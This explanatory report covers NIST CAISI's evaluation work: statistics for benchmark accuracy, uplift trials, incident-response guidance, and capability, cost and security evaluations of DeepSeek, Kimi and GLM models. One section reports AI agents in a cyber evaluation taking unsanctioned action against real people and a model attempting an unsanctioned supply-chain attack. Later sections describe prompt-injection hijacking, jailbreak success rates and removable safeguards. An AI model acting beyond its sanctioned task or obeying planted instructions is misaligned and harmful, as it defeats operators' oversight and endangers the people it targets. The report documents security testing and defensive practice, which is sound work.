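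The office has also promoted its approach abroad. In December 2025, it hosted the ten-member international network of government AI testers, which includes the European Union, Japan and Kenya. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the resulting agreement on automated tests as preliminary and similar in many ways to CAISI's own work, including NIST AI 800-2. The members also published a list of open questions and met again in Seoul in July 2026.

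### What a benchmark score says about other questions

NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026, covers the statistics in the last step. Its main distinction is between *benchmark accuracy*, which is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy*, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). Evaluators often report one number without saying which they mean.

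Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and a model always gives the same answers, 80 of them correct. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. But if the questions are a random sample from a much larger pool, its accuracy on the whole pool could be higher or lower. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from sample to sample, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about two standard errors either way, from 72% to 88%.

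A second model answers 84 of the same questions correctly, including eight that the first model missed, but it misses four that the first got right. It is clearly better on this benchmark, but the 95% interval for its lead across the whole pool of questions runs from about −3 to +11 points, so the first model could still be better across the pool. Running the same questions again wouldn't resolve this uncertainty. A new sample four times as large would roughly halve the interval's width.

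NIST suggests estimating generalized accuracy with *generalized linear mixed models*. In a simple version, the probability *p* that a model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability *a* and the question's difficulty *d*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

The analyst treats the questions' difficulties as a sample from a wider range, estimates that range from the results, and averages the AI model's probability of success across it. According to Jamison, NIST considers this approach more precise about uncertainty than simpler methods if the analyst specifies the statistical model correctly. It can also show features of the benchmark, such as which questions are unusually hard. However, benchmark designers often choose questions by hand or take whatever is available. An evaluator can't determine from the statistics what wider population such questions represent, so construct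 validity still depends on judgment.

Even a good estimate of generalized accuracy doesn't show how a system behaves once people are using it. For NIST AI 800-4, NIST held workshops with practitioners and reviewed research on monitoring AI after deployment.

### Measuring uplift

A benchmark tests a model alone, but many decisions depend on uplift, or how much the model helps a person. On November 24, 2026, NIST released a draft on evaluating uplift, NIST SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. Measuring uplift can help developers estimate marginal risk, which the office asks them to do in its misuse guidance.

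Researchers usually measure uplift with a randomized controlled trial. They assign people at random to work with or without AI, give both groups the same task and compare the results. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group does better because its members were more skilled. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies. Of the 16 studies they discussed, six were on biology and 15 were randomized trials.

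Sample size is an immediate problem, because the median study had only 110 participants. Suppose researchers divide that many people equally, and 11 of 55 succeed without AI while 19 of 55 succeed with it. The measured uplift is about 15 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −2 to +31, so the researchers couldn't rule out zero uplift or an uplift of 30 points. If a developer reported "no statistically significant uplift" from this trial, that would be weak evidence that its model is safe.

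Other difficulties come from the technology itself. Paskov and colleagues identify nine, and the one they consider most specific to language models is keeping the AI system the same throughout a study. A developer may update the model or its safety filters midway, so that early and late participants use different systems. The experts suggest saving a fixed version to use for the whole trial. A fixed version makes the result easier to interpret, but by the time researchers publish it, attackers may be using a better system.

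The control group is also hard to define. People who use AI every day may know things they learned from it, and some may use it secretly during the trial. Researchers must decide whether the control group can use search engines or older AI models. The trial measures the total benefit of AI if these tools are banned, but allowing them brings it closer to measuring what a new release adds, which is what an assessment of marginal risk requires. Two studies of the same model could therefore get different results just because their control groups had different rules.

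METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, ran into some of these problems when it measured programmers' productivity. Its first trial, with data from early 2025, found that experienced developers took 20% longer on tasks when they used AI. It began a larger trial that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If the people who benefit most stay away, the trial will underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered, and it had trouble measuring the time of developers who ran several agents at once.

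Misuse trials may not have exactly the same bias, since their volunteers only stand in for attackers. But students or scientists recruited for a biology trial may not resemble the people a developer is worried about. Some results also remain secret for security reasons. Researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, so others can't check how they handled these choices. NIST's guidance will be most useful if it helps evaluators choose control groups and decide how strong a conclusion a small trial can support.

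### When a test gets out of control

Testing can also cause harm. In 2026, UK AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target through software or services the target relies on.

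In October 2026, NIST's CAISI published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* with the NSA and CISA. Its voluntary advice is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise human oversight or the operator's limits on its task. The definition excludes actions that result from hijacking, because the agent is then following an attacker's instructions. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident but did not.

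The ten practices cover five stages:

- **Prepare:** Set technical controls and train staff to respond.
- **Detect:** Monitor for unexpected activity, and check and protect the monitoring systems.
- **Respond:** Preserve evidence and stop the activity.
- **Recover:** Confirm that containment works before restarting the agent.
- **Report:** Contact affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

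The preparation advice is the most relevant to test design. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving agents only the access they need, discarding computing environments after one use, and limiting communication between agents. They also recommend restricting agents to approved network addresses where possible, stating the limits of the task clearly, and being able to shut an agent down quickly. They advise operators to expect agents to find and exploit security mistakes frequently. Several of these measures would also help prevent cheating, because clear limits and a restricted network make it harder for an agent to look up answers or attack an outside system.

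The agencies ask each organization to set its own criteria for how serious an incident is and leave further work on severity scores for later. Until there is a common scale, two laboratories could rate the same event differently. More guidance may follow from a May 2026 workshop with over 400 participants. In *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST lists possible next steps, including an update to its general guide to cybersecurity incidents and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users.

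## What did its evaluations of DeepSeek and other Chinese models find?

CAISI found that the leading Chinese models were less capable overall than the best US models of the time, and in May 2026 it put the gap at about eight months. Its findings on cost and security changed more. In 2025, a comparable US model was cheaper to use than DeepSeek's best model, but by 2026 DeepSeek was usually cheaper. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 withstood attacks better than the other Chinese models CAISI tested.

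### The September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI published the first of these evaluations on September 30, 2025, after it was directed in the AI Action Plan to study leading Chinese models. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks included private ones that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies. Staff ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models instead of using the company's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

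The best US model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. CAISI republished many of the scores that December, when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI. All figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
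| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

The gap varied widely. GPT-5 solved nearly twice as many Cybench puzzles as V3.1 but was less than one point ahead on MMLU-Pro. V3.1 beat Opus 4 in science and mathematics. It also beat gpt-oss, the only open-weight US model in the comparison, on six of these eight benchmarks. A company that wanted to run a model on its own servers could therefore have read the results differently from one choosing among all available models.

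CAISI found that one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. This means V3.1 cost about 54% more (1/0.65 ≈ 1.54), not 35% more as MeriTalk (2025) reported.

The security results were much worse for DeepSeek. Agents based on R1-0528, its most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than agents based on leading US models to follow an attacker's planted instructions. CAISI's announcement gives only this ratio, not how often the attacks worked. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. TechRepublic reported ranges of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for US models.

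DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. Downloads of DeepSeek models from sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Downloads are only a rough measure of adoption, because a single downloaded copy may serve thousands of people or never be used.

### Lutnick's reading and the objections

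Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the announcement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The first claim fits the hacking results but overstates the small gaps in general knowledge. The second goes well beyond the evidence, because CAISI tested models from only one foreign developer. The hijacking results are still a good reason not to let an agent built on these DeepSeek models handle passwords or private email without strong protections. The announcement doesn't report any hidden backdoors, which Commerce had told the office to look for.

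MeriTalk pointed out that the US models did not include xAI's Grok, which others had found to produce misinformation and hateful language. Adding Grok might have changed the US scores, though not DeepSeek's. All four US models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so CAISI's general statements about jailbreaks and propaganda in "U.S. models" are broader than its sample.

The cost comparison also depended on the choice of US model. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, CAISI compared V3.1 with a smaller US model so that the two would perform similarly, and its report explained the choice and acknowledged the comparison's limits. The method is reasonable because a buyer wants the cheapest model that can do the job. But it shows only that one US model was better value, which is narrower than CAISI's headline finding that DeepSeek's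 models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models".

The marketing agency Winsome Marketing complained that CAISI hadn't specified which political narratives it tested or how it judged their accuracy. The announcement left this out, but the full report has a section on the method, which CAISI referred readers to in its Kimi evaluation. The score is the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model agrees with when answering a set of questions.

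The Kimi results suggest that this score depends heavily on language. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points when asked in Chinese, similar to R1-0528, but only 7% in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. Users therefore can't infer from a single ratio, such as "four times as many", how much propaganda they would meet in their own language. CAISI had expanded its questions since the DeepSeek report, so readers can't compare these percentages with the earlier ones.

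The political framing was strongest in that first announcement, where Lutnick's verdict came before the detailed findings. CAISI's later pages on Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 carry no statement from the secretary. They also contain findings that don't fit a simple story of US dominance, such as Kimi K2 Thinking's score on SMT 2025, which was the highest of any model in the table. But adoption of the model was low. In its first month, it had only 10% as many downloads from Hugging Face as R1 had in its first month, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss.

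### How CAISI measured an eight-month lag

CAISI (2026) reported on May 1 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but about eight months behind the leading US models. To get this figure, CAISI combined results from tests of very different difficulty. It used a method based on *item response theory*, which education researchers developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as a question.

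The equation is the simple one from NIST AI 800-3 in another form, with θ (theta) for the model's ability and δ (delta) for the task's difficulty:

*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of completing the task. The chance approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty, and 0% as ability falls below it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

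It then converts ability to a points scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400) ≈ 14 times as high. If V4 completes a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, which is a 93% chance of success.

The same gap looks much smaller on easy tasks. If V4 completes a task 90% of the time, its odds of success are 9 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then about 127 to 1, which is a success rate of about 99%, so its lead is 9 percentage points instead of 43. This is one reason two models can have similar scores on an easy benchmark even when their scores on a hard one differ widely.

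To convert score differences into months, CAISI plots the scores against release dates. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The trend lines for the two countries' best models were also roughly eight months apart. This method compares only public releases, so it leaves out any unreleased models that are stronger.

Each score has a margin of error of only 28 points, but that margin doesn't account for the choice of benchmarks. The method also gives each model a single ability score, although V4's strengths were uneven. V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's main comparison, but its overall score was 199 points lower. Three of those four benchmarks were high school mathematics contests on which both models scored above 90%, so they did little to distinguish the models.

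### Why DeepSeek's own tests gave a better result

CAISI noted that DeepSeek's published results put V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI's own tests did not show the same parity, especially on tasks that DeepSeek had left out of its report.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (285 hard hacking puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |
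| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; non-public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning; semi-private set) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Three high school mathematics contests | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |

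Developers have a reason to publish only flattering results. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. Public tasks may also have leaked into a model's training data, a risk CAISI reduces with PortBench, a benchmark it built and keeps private. DeepSeek V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 34 on PortBench.

That contrast may mean that V4's training suited public tests, but PortBench is also harder and involves a different kind of programming. V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes as public, so leaked tasks can't be the whole explanation. A faulty setup is less likely, because CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond.

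Private tests are harder for outsiders to check. In May 2026, CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench, and readers need one to judge how well the benchmark represents programming in general. CAISI also limited how much text an agent could process on each task, which may have affected some models more than others.

The pattern appeared again with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. Z.ai placed its coding ability roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8, and found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. CAISI otherwise took care to be fair to GLM-5.2. For example, it used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests and said scores were 5–10% lower without it.

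### Do other estimates agree?

The main outside estimates cover only hacking, and they generally put the gap at less than eight months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 and V4 were four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for models released through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on an index from the research group Epoch AI.

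CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 overall, putting it about six months behind, but similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking, where it was only four months behind. UK AISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it. UK AISI treats the result on longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

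The eight-month figure for V4 is therefore compatible with shorter estimates for hacking. It's less clear whether the overall gap shrank to six months between V4 and GLM-5.2, because the two models scored almost the same on PortBench and the science tests, and CAISI had slightly changed its set of benchmarks.

The July 2026 estimate for Kimi K3 is even less certain, because UK AISI and CAISI based its overall hacking score on a single benchmark. That benchmark, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks in which models try to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, although CAISI had given GLM-5.2 21% on the same benchmark in its own report that month. Kimi K3 also ranked ahead of GLM-5.2 in the simulated attack on a company network, reaching step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for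 the best US models.

A lag in months is also a poor predictor of future gaps. UK AISI warned that the recent gap didn't show whether open-weight models would soon match the large gains in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

### The cost finding reversed

CAISI compared the cost of V4 with that of a US model of similar ability and price. It excluded models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, the unit of text that developers bill for, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper than it on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

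This is the opposite of the 2025 result, but the two comparisons used different models and tasks. The new comparison covered only tasks that both models completed. It also left out PortBench, because CAISI's cost method didn't work with its scoring, and ARC-AGI-2, because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run.

Which model is cheaper for a particular buyer depends on the work. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million tokens of output, against $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini, but more than twice as much for new input ($1.74 against $0.75). For input stored from earlier in the task, DeepSeek charged about a fifth of GPT-5.4 mini's price. That lower price helps most with agents, which often reread the same material at each step.

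V4 was much cheaper than Opus 4.5, a top US model. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI estimated a cost of $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4 at the developers' advertised prices. CAISI found a smaller price advantage because it compared V4 with a small, cheap model. Neither comparison includes the cost of a security failure.

### Better resistance, but removable safeguards

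CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, hiding them in emails, calendar events and documents. It used separate practice scenarios to find the most effective attack for each situation. None of the attacks succeeded in the final test. This was a much better result than DeepSeek's in 2025, although the tests differed.

CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist these attacks longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed US ones. This second test covered only one attacker's task and one way of delivering the attack. The office had already found that new attacks can succeed where old ones fail, so the perfect score against public attacks does not guarantee safety.

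GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused to build an attack when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which had no openly malicious wording. The refusals seem to have depended on how a request was phrased, which an attacker can easily change.

GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the US models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. The result is evidence of weaker refusals, but it doesn't establish how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

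CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own cloud servers and says results may differ on the developers' online services, especially for security and safeguards. For example, a service could add filters that a downloaded model lacks. CAISI also tested only what people could get from the models through prompts. Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals by altering its parameters, so CAISI regards its results as a minimum for how easily someone could misuse the model.

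CAISI tested the capabilities of the leading US models with some safeguards turned off, to measure their full ability, but turned the safeguards back on for the security tests. An attacker using the public versions might therefore get less help from a stronger US model than from a weaker Chinese one that doesn't refuse.

This concern grew with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14, 2026, according to NIST. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that CAISI published an assessment of the model's hacking ability on September 17 and ranked it the most capable open-weight model in that field. In Anthropic's own simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose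 these tests itself, but its finding that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks without human help is consistent with CAISI's ranking. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use the same ability to find and fix flaws.
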